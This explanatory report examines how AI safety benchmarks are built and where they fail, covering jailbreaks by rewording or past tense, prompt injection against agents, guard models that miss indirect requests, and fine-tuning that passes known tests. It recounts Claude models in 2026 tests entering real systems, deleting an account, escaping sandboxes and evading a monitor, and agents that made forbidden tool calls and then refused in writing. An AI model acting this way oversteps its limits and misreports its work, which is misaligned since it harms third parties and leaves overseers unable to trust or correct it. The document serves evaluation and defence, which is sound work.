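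The researchers then checked three leading benchmarks of the time against the 45. HarmBench covered 12 of them, and HEx-PHI, which is based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies, covered 23. SALAD-Bench, which combines eight earlier benchmarks, covered the most, at 32 (71%). All three lacked prompts on automated decision-making, non-consensual nudity, deterring people from democratic participation, disrupting social order, unfair market practices, sowing division, and discrimination. Automated decision-making was a striking omission, since the rules in all three jurisdictions address it. When the researchers gave models a person's financial profile and asked whether to approve a loan, most models decided without warning against relying on the answer.

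These counts depend on how the researchers matched prompts to categories. For instance, HarmBench's request for an email telling a voter that a party stuffed ballot boxes could arguably count as sowing division.

AIR-Bench has prompts in all 314 narrow categories, but only about 18 in each (5,694 in total). A model that refused all 18 prompts in a category could still have a true failure rate there of up to 15%. Most of the prompts are variations on 1,873 originals, which Zeng and colleagues rewrote in uncommon dialects or with appeals to authority. If a model always responded the same way to every version of a request, each category would contain only about six independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise to 39%. Such a benchmark is good for finding categories in which a model fails badly, but it cannot show that a model is safe in any one category.

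### Risks that nobody has listed

A list compiled from laws and policies contains only harms that somebody has written down. Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it.

| What the benchmark tests | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known risks with preset triggers | 170 | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts |
| New instances of risks that people already understand | 33 | A program that keeps mutating prompts until one works |
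| Documented failures that safety testing has neglected | 5 | Worse performance on data unlike the training data |
| Unforeseen behaviour | 2 | Several agents interacting, to see what emerges |

The number in the last row is small partly because nobody can write a test prompt for a harm they have not thought of. The two exceptions used more open-ended procedures. In one, language models wrote large numbers of new tests, some of which exposed behaviour that got worse as models grew larger. Finding more unexpected behaviour will take open-ended searches and reports of real incidents, because another fixed list would cover only what its writers had already thought of.

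The review identified a second problem, which developers could fix more easily. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) list the risks they leave out. For the other 138, readers have to work out the gaps themselves, and may mistake a good score for evidence that a model is safe in general.

### Languages and real conversations

Two of the grid's columns are nearly empty across the whole field. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 for testing or improving language model safety. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English and another 10 only in Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages, but by machine translation from English. The other 143 together covered 31 languages.

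Translating a prompt keeps its content, so a translated benchmark will miss harms that depend on local slurs, laws or politics. When a benchmark lists many languages, a buyer should therefore check whether speakers of those languages wrote any of the prompts.

Very few of the datasets contained natural conversations between users and models. People, mostly the researchers themselves, had written about half of the datasets by hand. Of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023, 21 consisted entirely of text language models had generated. The share of datasets that took some or all of their prompts from older ones rose from 10 of 43 in 2023 to 34 of 59 in 2024.

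### Why more benchmarks may not mean more coverage

Because so much is recycled, a developer can report eight safety scores that rest on much less than eight times the evidence of one. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues measured the overlap in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published in August 2026.

Item response theory comes from human exams. It estimates how strong each candidate is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, the candidates were 192 language models and the questions were 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. The probability that a model gives the answer that the benchmark rewards is

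$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability on that benchmark, $b$ is the item's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. Each model thus gets eight ability scores. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could produce the correlations between the scores. This step used the 134 models that had a valid mark on every item.

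One trait explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three as follows:

- *Refusal strictness* links HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (a test with unusual writing styles). OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, belongs to the same trait but in reverse.
- *Truthfulness* links TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, although the latter consists of harmful requests.
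- *Contextual harm* links AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a set of health questions.

Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had a correlation of 0.89, so reporting both adds little to reporting one. Averaging both with other tests also gives refusal extra weight. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard scores were between −0.67 and −0.77, meaning models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relation between the two kinds of refusal, but their sample was much smaller, so these correlations are better evidence on whether there is a trade-off.

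The evidence for the third trait is weaker. AdvBench consists of short, blunt requests with almost no context. It and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues graded by string matching, so the trait may partly reflect a shared grader. They say that they cannot decide conclusively between two traits and three.

Safety could have more than the three dimensions found, because factor analysis can find only traits that the chosen tests measure, and none of the eight tests involved an agent with tools. The researchers also removed items on which every model gave the same result, since these reveal no differences between models. The analysis would therefore miss a harm that every model commits.

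An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), found a different kind of redundancy. It combined the results of ordinary capability tests, such as mathematics and reasoning, into one score for each of 26 chat models, and compared this with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. The correlation was 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% for TruthfulQA. A company could raise such scores just by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing".

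This criticism did not apply to jailbreak tests. When Ren and colleagues ran three types of attack on HarmBench's requests, models' resistance had a correlation of −28% to −43% with their ability, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and the correlations may have changed since.

### Whether refusal in chat carries over to agents

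Agents can do harm through their actions as well as their words, and they can refuse a request in writing after carrying it out. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated tools from fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data that the models should not have accessed. In some runs, the model made the forbidden tool call and then refused in its final message. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 jailbreak attempts. A grader that read only the final message would have marked these runs as safe.

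Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared chat and tool use more directly. They wrote 384 harmful requests in three matched versions: for plain chat, for a model with tools, and for a model with tools and a jailbreak-style prompt. They used fixed rules to check each tool call for violations such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. The table gives the results for chat and for ordinary tool use.

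| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, among requests refused in chat | The same, with a safety reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B look equally safe in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Command R had a low rate of unsafe calls partly because it seldom used tools, even for harmless requests. It made a tool call on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

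Only the tool versions in the experiment name the tools to use, so some of the difference from the chat versions may come from the wording. All five models are also open-weight and well behind the current frontier.

In both of these studies, the user asks for something harmful. Harmful instructions can also come from material an agent reads while doing a legitimate task, which is known as prompt injection. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 120 cases, each a 64-turn conversation in a simulated workplace. The attacker's instructions appeared in a file of working procedures, an email or a web page. Across five models, the attack's success rate ranged from 40% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (GPT-5.1). On average, instructions in procedure files worked 69% of the time and those on web pages 38%, which suggests that agents are less careful with sources they have reason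 to trust.

CLAWSAFETY's main experiment had no matching chat test, so it cannot show how much less safe the models are as agents than in chat, although the paper's full title contrasts "safe" language models with unsafe agents. Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools), and the attack success rate ranged from 40.0% to 48.6%. They conclude that safety depends on the framework as well as the model. This is plausible, but with 120 cases per framework, the margin of error on that 8.6-point difference is about 12 points either way if the samples are independent.

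### From chat to robots

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested the last row of the grid, harm that the user did not ask for. Each of its eleven tasks combines a harmless instruction with a danger in the surroundings. In one, a person in a family kitchen asks the robot to move a knife off a chopping board, and the only free space is a child's toy box. The safe response is to decline and tell somebody.

Alt presented every task in six settings. In the first, the model reads a description and says what an imagined robot should do. In the last, it controls a simulated robot arm, one command at a time. The information that reveals the danger is available in all six. If the model declines, a scripted operator presses it up to three times without mentioning the danger. Six models completed 11,480 episodes, including harmless versions of the tasks and versions with a safe way to finish.

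The share of hazardous episodes that ended in the unsafe action rose from 14% in the first setting to 47% in the last. For the knife, it was 4 of 240 episodes when the model gave a single answer and 69 of 120 when it acted step by step. But the average conceals a sharp division between models:

| Model | Unsafe in chat | Unsafe in the robot simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
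| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

The three closed models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2) showed no measurable increase. The GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude stayed between 11% and 31%. Safety in chat therefore carried over to other settings for only some models. DeepSeek scored as well as the GPT models in chat but was much less safe elsewhere. Alt counted answers blocked by a provider's filter as refusals, so filters may account for some of the closed models' advantage.

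In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had pointed out the hazard before it acted, so asking a model whether something is dangerous would have missed most of these failures.

The estimates are rough because there were only eleven tasks. The 95% interval for the overall increase of 33 points runs from 22 to 43. Grading also changed between settings, from a language model that read the answers to a program that checked the simulator's state. Alt marked 50 of the answers himself and agreed with the language model on 48, so grading is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

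### The Claude intrusions of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside company had built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They did say that it had no internet access, but it had access because of a configuration error.

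- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target, which had almost the same name. It downloaded user data and deleted a user account. This happened in four separate runs.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real.
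- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It then entered another organisation's system.

Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and that they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems and reported them when it released earlier models.

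Anthropic's pre-release tests still did not reveal anything this serious, because they had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted area. A grid would probably not have revealed this gap either. Anthropic ran many tests in the cell for "cybercrime" and "agent with tools", so it would have looked full, but the failure depended on a combination of conditions within that cell.

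The gap also affected which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. One version was trained on impossible tasks, where it earned reward by accepting failure. The other version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found it more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Tests that included an impossible task might have shown a clearer difference.

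After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it is one compared with Mythos 5. But the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than either new model, and Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company.

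These percentages do not estimate how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. An automated auditor kept adjusting the scenario to draw out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. In every harmful run, the model also believed, correctly, that some part of the situation was fake. Anthropic does not know how often real users create the conditions that led to the failures.

The company has added three kinds of scenario to its standard pre-release tests:

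- capture-the-flag exercises whose only solution is outside the permitted area
- tasks that a model cannot finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which it runs)
- a simplified copy of an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI platform Hugging Face

No released Claude model carried out the attack in the third scenario. Anthropic is also adding tests that last thousands of turns and tests with several agents, and says other gaps probably remain.

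In Anthropic's defence, the models were running without their usual safeguards, as is standard in tests of hacking ability, and had been instructed to attack something. Anthropic ran the filters from its public products on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, and found that the cyberattack filters would have blocked all three. A separate filter, which checks each action its coding agent proposes, would have stopped two. This is good reason to think the same events would not have happened when an ordinary customer was using the models.

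The reply is less convincing for tasks that do not look like hacking. The cyberattack filters reacted within the first few thousand tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack. The sandbox tests involved ordinary software and data engineering, yet Mythos 5 still tried to escape the sandbox in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

One of Anthropic's internal monitors would also probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. All of these findings come from Anthropic's own investigation. The company has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts and to its employees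 for a separate investigation.

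## Testing with prompts unlike the benchmark's

A model can refuse a harmful request but comply when the same request is worded differently, even though a coverage grid would put both versions in the same cell. Researchers call a prompt out-of-distribution if it differs in wording, language, format or setting from the prompts that developers used to train or test the model. A benchmark score is weak evidence about how a model will respond to such prompts unless somebody has checked that it refuses them too.

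### Why refusals may not carry over

During safety training, a model earns reward for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, however it tells them apart. Suppose most of the harmful examples are direct questions in English with words like "steal" or "bomb" in them. A model that refuses prompts with those features will earn almost as much reward as one that works out what the user wants to do, and it will also do well on a benchmark written in the same style. A test that distinguishes the two models needs prompts that have a harmful aim but lack those features.

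Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, named this problem mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, for example, refused requests in plain English but complied with some of the same requests when they were encoded. The researchers could not see either company's training data, so they could only infer that it lacked such prompts. They also warned that the problem might be worse in bigger models, because more capable models can interpret requests in more forms that safety training did not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls the same problem overfitting, because refusals fit the patterns of a limited training set too closely.

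Safety training sometimes carries over to conditions it didn't cover. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents worked on tasks where exceeding their authorisation was profitable. Training them to respect one overall allowance also reduced violations when the researchers reworded the authorisation or gave each account its own limit. But in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), models that copied a safe agent carried its behaviour over to new tasks less well than models that copied an unsafe one, although both learned the training tasks about equally well. Testers therefore have to measure whether safety training carries over for each particular model and change.

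### The past-tense gap

The best-known gap of this kind appears when harmful requests are put in the past tense. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model rephrase 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests and 57% of the rephrased ones. With 20 rephrasings of each request, it complied at least once for 88% of them. The 57% is fairer to compare with the 1%, because 20 rephrasings give the model 20 chances to fail. The 88% is also the highest figure from three graders, and another grader's figure was 65%.

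The change of tense worked on nearly all requests about hacking and fraud but on fewer about harassment or sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests about harassment or sexual content contain more words that reveal the intent in any tense.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals, and tested it on the other 50. When the refusal examples made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal rose from 3% to 22%. The model could therefore learn to refuse past-tense requests when its training included some.

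A question about the past may be a genuine history question, so answering it is not always a failure. The attack succeeded on 84% of requests with OpenAI's o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that many of these answers contained only general information. In a later test by OpenAI (2025), Claude Opus 4 was asked how people had promoted racism in the past, and it gave a list that included segregation laws, propaganda and biased schoolbooks. OpenAI counted this as a failure, though much of the list could be taught in a school history lesson.

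That test covered 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to past-tense wording. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed on it more consistently, while o3 was clearly more resistant. Several older jailbreaks, such as telling the model to play an unrestricted character, had largely stopped working on the Claude models. A model that resisted one kind of unusual wording could therefore still be vulnerable to another.

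### How far benchmarks rely on loaded words

Golchin and Wetter argue that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench rely heavily on openly incriminating language. Common phrases include "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". Someone who wanted help with a crime would have good reason to avoid such phrases, so a benchmark full of them mainly tests how a model responds to people who state their criminal intent.

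This is plausible, but Golchin and Wetter did not compare the benchmarks with a sample of real attacks. Their main evidence about vocabulary is a set of word clouds, which show the most frequent phrases but not how many prompts contain one.

Across ten models, the average attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 10.55% to 79.10% when such language was removed. That increase would be alarming if only the wording had changed, but the rewriting also moved the requests from the real world into invented settings. A model might reasonably refuse to plan a real fraud but agree to describe a fictional one, if the description would not help a real fraudster. Because the wording and the setting changed together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed to the increase.

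The grader counted an answer to a rewritten prompt as a success only if it was harmful in terms of the original aim and practical outside the invented setting. It judged answers to the original prompts only on harm, so the stricter standard for the rewritten prompts probably made the increase look smaller than it was. However, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the prompts and graded the answers. If it misjudged what counts as the same request while rewriting, it could easily make the same mistake while grading.

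Three people rated 100 of the answers, and the grader agreed with their majority on harm 90% of the time. This supports the grades but doesn't show whether each pair of prompts asked for the same thing. To check this, reviewers would need to see both prompts and decide whether a full answer to one would satisfy the other.

Even a poor result from that check would probably not erase the effect, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. If reviewers rejected 30% of the pairs, and the models had complied with every rejected rewrite, the success rate on the remaining pairs would still be about 70%. Under the same assumption, reviewers would have to reject about 77% of the pairs to bring the rate down to the original 10.55%.

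Some requests pose a harder problem because they change from forbidden to permitted when the stated purpose is removed. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a bot that automates hate speech. A request for a bot that just posts messages would get similar code, and any developer would allow it. A model that refuses the first request and answers the second has not necessarily made a mistake.

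To avoid this, Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 179 prompts about weapons and malicious code that they consider useful only for causing harm. They report that many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older benchmarks got much less useful help from models on this set, but they give no figures. The large increase on HarmBench may therefore overstate how well rewording works for the most serious requests.

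### The same request at three levels of explicitness

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a better-controlled test. He took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, including HarmBench, and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly, and the blunt version states it without softening it. He sampled eight answers to every version and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once.

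The table shows how many of the 647 requests two models answered, and the share that four guard models flagged. Karne had set each guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

| Version | Answered by Gemma 4 31B | Answered by Qwen3-32B | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 | Flagged by Qwen3Guard | Flagged by WildGuard | Flagged by gpt-oss-safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect | 340 | 482 | 15% | 40% | 54% | 59% |
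| Direct | 71 | 114 | 77% | 89% | 88% | 74% |
| Blunt | 12 | 27 | 94% | 99% | 99% | 76% |

Gemma answered 28 times as many requests in the indirect version as in the blunt one. Two annotators compared the indirect, direct and blunt versions in 100 sets and judged that all three made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but often rated the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. Their judgments are therefore good evidence that the indirect version is less explicit than the other two, but not that the blunt version is more explicit than the direct one.

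An indirect request might also be milder, in which case the model would be right to answer it. Karne checked this by grading the answers against the original wording. Gemma refused the blunt version of 344 requests every time but answered a softer version. For 297 of these requests (86%), two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. The annotators also judged about 200 of the answers and found that nearly all gave usable help with the original request.

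The indirect versions differed from the direct ones in more than explicitness. They were also the longest, with a median of 46 tokens against 20 for the direct ones, and some added a hypothetical frame or a pretext. Part of the effect may come from the frame. The set also lacks some of the most dangerous requests, because the model that wrote the versions refused 29 of them, mostly on biology.

### Why a guard model may not fill the gap

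Developers often rely on guard models to catch what the main model misses. Karne tested four guard models and found that they were weakest on the requests that Gemma answered. Among the indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of those that Gemma refused but only 4% of those that it answered. The best guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only when they were worded more softly.

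Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of the blunt requests but missed about 250 of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered. At the 99% rate, it would have missed about three. This undermines the common practice of estimating a product's safety by assuming that a guard's detection rate on one kind of prompt holds for another. A tester has to run the model and the guard on the same prompts and count the requests that get past both.

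Karne found that no pair of monitors beat the best single monitor when the false-alarm rate was held at 1%. The test covered all 21 pairs of seven monitors, three of which read the main model's internal activity, and either monitor in a pair could flag a request.

Further training helped the guard but could also teach it the wrong cue. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests at all three levels, with ordinary harmless prompts for contrast. The share of answered indirect requests that it caught rose from 24% to 98%, but it now flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Indirect wording had appeared almost only in harmful training examples, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. When Karne added harmless requests at all three levels, false alarms on indirect wording fell to 1.1%, and the guard still caught 89% of the harmful requests.

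### Changing one word

Changing even a single word can affect whether a model refuses a prompt. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless prompts that a model wrongly refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open-weight models. As a control, they replaced a word they expected to have no influence. This changed refusals by at most 2 points, and every interval included zero.

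The effect also works in the other direction. When the researchers added one unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts, refusals rose by 10 to 49 points. A benchmark can therefore make a model look safer just by using more alarming words.

These effects are much smaller than the 69-point rise that Golchin and Wetter reported, as expected from changing a single word. They are also easier to interpret, because the control shows that not every edit has the same effect. But Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the model refused, so their results do not show how harmful the answers were.

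The researchers chose 24 words by hand that they expected to reduce refusals, in six groups such as educational and professional terms, but none of the groups reduced them. The effects of words also varied between models. When the researchers ranked words by their effect on each model's internal state, the other models' rankings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.76 with the ranking for Qwen3.5-4B. Reworded prompts that expose weaknesses in one model may therefore miss weaknesses in others.

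### Other languages and longer conversations

Translation changes nearly every surface feature of a prompt, but it does not always weaken refusals. In OpenAI's test, translation alone was largely ineffective against Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, although both were vulnerable to a change of tense. OpenAI's o3 complied with a few requests in languages with little training text. How different a prompt looks to a person therefore does not reliably predict how the model will respond.

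In some of these languages, such as Guaraní, Claude resisted attacks seemingly because it didn't understand the requests. This kind of safety can disappear when the next version of a model understands the language better. A language test therefore needs to include harmless requests of similar difficulty. If the model can't answer those either, its low attack success rate isn't evidence that it has learned to refuse. The graders also need to be checked in each language, since one that works in English may misclassify answers in Guaraní.

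To test a model in long conversations, testers often replay old ones. OpenAI did this to test whether users could talk a model out of its developer's instructions, using conversations that human testers had written against OpenAI's own models. The two Claude models did slightly better than o3, but both sometimes gave way when a user kept pressing. OpenAI warns that the comparison is not strict, because other models may have weaknesses that those conversations don't test. The replayed user messages also don't change in response to what the new model writes.

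*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) found that past-tense wording still worked as an attack on three image generators, and that the images became more harmful over the first few turns. But the attacker asked for more harmful images at each turn, so the length of the conversation may not be the cause. To isolate the effect of length, a tester can put the same request at the start of one conversation and at the end of a long, harmless one.

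### How to run a paired test

A paired test compares two versions of the same request that differ in one feature. It has six steps:

1. **Choose one feature.** The planned use of the model should decide which. A public helpline might test indirect wording, and a bank in Brazil might test Portuguese.
2. **Write the pairs.** Each pair keeps the aim, the amount of detail and the setting the same. Reviewers who do not know the model's answers then judge whether a full answer to one version would satisfy the other, and the tester drops the pairs that fail.
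3. **Add controls.** Harmless requests should go through the same change, to show whether it affects the model's understanding or its general willingness to help. A neutral edit to the harmful requests shows how much the results move for no particular reason.
4. **Run both versions in the same way.** Each version needs a fresh conversation, the same settings, the same filters and the same number of tries.
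5. **Grade blind.** The grader should see the original request and the answer, but not which version produced it. People should check a sample from both versions, because a grader that makes more mistakes on one of them will create a false difference.
6. **Report the difference with an interval.** The report should also give the number of pairs that changed in each direction.

Testing only one phrasing of each version of a prompt may not be enough. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested whether models refuse more often when a prompt mentions legal authority. With the Apertus model, a claim to be a lawyer led to 34 refusals in its original wording and 57 when paraphrased. Both counts were far higher than without the claim, but a tester who used only one phrasing would have badly misjudged the size of the effect.

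Let $n$ be the number of pairs, $b$ the number in which only the changed version drew a harmful answer, and $c$ the number in which only the original did. The difference $d$ and its approximate 95% interval are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad d\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Pairs where both versions had the same result do not affect the difference. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so near-duplicate requests would make the interval too narrow. If each request has several phrasings or answers, the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole requests, as Karne did.

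The numbers in the following example are invented. A tester writes 200 harmful requests in direct and indirect wording and gets these results:

| | Indirect: harmful answer | Indirect: no harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Direct: harmful answer** | 5 | 3 |
| **Direct: no harmful answer** | 25 | 167 |

The attack success rate is 4% with direct wording (8 of 200) and 15% with indirect wording (30 of 200). Here $b=25$ and $c=3$, so the difference is 11 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 16. A tester who used only the direct wording would have missed the higher rate.

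The tester also makes the same change to 200 harmless requests. The model refuses 10 of the direct versions and 12 of the indirect ones. It refuses six requests only when they are indirect and four only when they are direct, a difference of 1 point with an interval from about −2 to 4. Indirect wording has little effect on how the model treats harmless requests, so the 11-point gap probably reflects a specific failure to recognise harm. If the model had instead refused 30 of the direct harmless requests and only 8 of the indirect ones, indirect wording would more likely have made it more compliant in general. The model would still be giving the extra harmful answers, but training it only to refuse more indirect requests could bring back the over-refusal that the wording had removed.

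*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) reports tests of a small medical model on 250 requests. Reframing the requests to look legitimate raised attack success by 24.0 points, with an interval from 19.1 to 28.9. With the reframing, 69 requests went from no harmful answer to a harmful one, and 2 went the other way. Two cruder changes, which just ordered the model to comply, raised the rate by 3 to 4 points, and paired tests could not distinguish either increase from chance.

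## How fine-tuning can pass a known test and leave a model unsafe

Developers usually respond to failures like these by fine-tuning the model on examples of the right behaviour and running the test again. If the score improves, they know the model handles the test's prompts better, but they do not yet know whether, or how far, the improvement extends to other prompts.

Call the region of prompts that the tuning affects K, and let $k$ be K's share of the harmful requests that the model receives in real use. Suppose that before tuning the model fails on a share $r$ of harmful requests, inside K and outside it, and that the tuning removes every failure inside K and none outside. A test drawn from K then gives a perfect score, while

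$$\text{failure rate in use} = (1-k)\,r$$

If K makes up 2% of harmful requests and the old failure rate was 30%, the new failure rate in real use is 0.98 × 0.30 = 29.4%. The failure rate has dropped by 30 percentage points on the test but by only 0.6 points in real use.

Tuning usually has some effect outside K as well. If it removes a share $g$ of the failures there, the rate in use becomes $(1-k)(1-g)\,r$:

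| Share of failures removed outside K | Failure rate on the test | Failure rate in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 29.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 0% | 2.9% |

The test score is the same in every row because $g$ affects only prompts that the test does not contain. To estimate $g$, a tester must run a second set of prompts, from outside K, before and after the tuning. If the failure rate on that set falls from 30% to 24%, for example, $g$ is 20%. An attacker who notices that the model refuses everything in K will use other prompts and, if $g$ is zero, will still succeed 30% of the time.

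A developer can end up with an unsafe model that passes a known test by training on the test items or close imitations of them, by choosing the version of the model that scores best, or by penalising bad behaviour only where a monitor can detect it.

### Training on the test or on something very like it

Public benchmarks are on the web, and developers collect web text in bulk, so test items can get into the training data by accident. A developer can also put them there on purpose. HarmBench, for example, has rules against this, but outsiders can't check whether a company has followed them.

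*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a developer could gain by training a model on benchmark questions. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary material plus worked answers to half the questions in six mathematics and science benchmarks. It averaged 47.2%, against 38.4% for a model fine-tuned on the ordinary material alone. They also tried using the benchmark questions in a short run of reinforcement learning, where the model gets rewards for its own answers and never sees a worked one. This made no significant difference.

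These benchmarks tested reasoning, not safety. A model can probably learn refusals from test items more easily than it can learn mathematics, because the same stock refusal is the right answer to every harmful request in the set.

A developer without access to a public benchmark can still produce something close to it by writing thousands of blunt harmful requests in English and pairing each with a refusal. Fine-tuning on these pairs covers the benchmark's whole style, so new test items in that style, even ones the developer has never seen, will not reveal unsafe behaviour outside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, rephrased their training and test requests in the same way, so the success of their fine-tuning is good evidence that it works on past-tense requests but very little evidence that it works on other kinds of rewording.

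More varied training data can enlarge K. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections built by the software company Quickium. The paper measures performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks) with recall (the share of attacks that the detector flags). The first version did well on prompts like those it had trained on but scored only 0.46 on data from another source. Adding more languages and types of attack to the training data raised this to 0.87. Stronger regularisation, a standard way to discourage memorising, then added less than 0.05. Some of the new training material may have resembled the held-out data, so the improvement on a completely new kind of attack could be smaller.

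### Choosing the version with the best score

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training and test several before deciding which to release. Selecting a checkpoint by its test score can inflate that score even if nobody trains on the test.

A clean score on 400 prompts normally rules out a failure rate above 0.75%, because a model that bad would pass only 5% of the time. But suppose a developer tests 20 checkpoints that all have a failure rate of 0.75%. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them gets a clean score is

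$$1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The 95% bound has to rise to about 1.5% to allow for 20 attempts, and to 1.9% for 100. Checkpoints from the same run share most of what they have learned, so their results would be correlated and the true correction smaller. Luck of this kind is a fairly mild problem. Choosing among checkpoints does more harm when they really differ, because it favours the one that has adapted best to K, which may be no better outside K.

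The same thing happens with any setting that a developer picks by its test score. GuardNet gives each prompt a number and flags the prompt if that number exceeds a threshold. On the company's own 50-prompt test, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. On JBB-Behaviors, which combines JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones, F1 was only 0.714.

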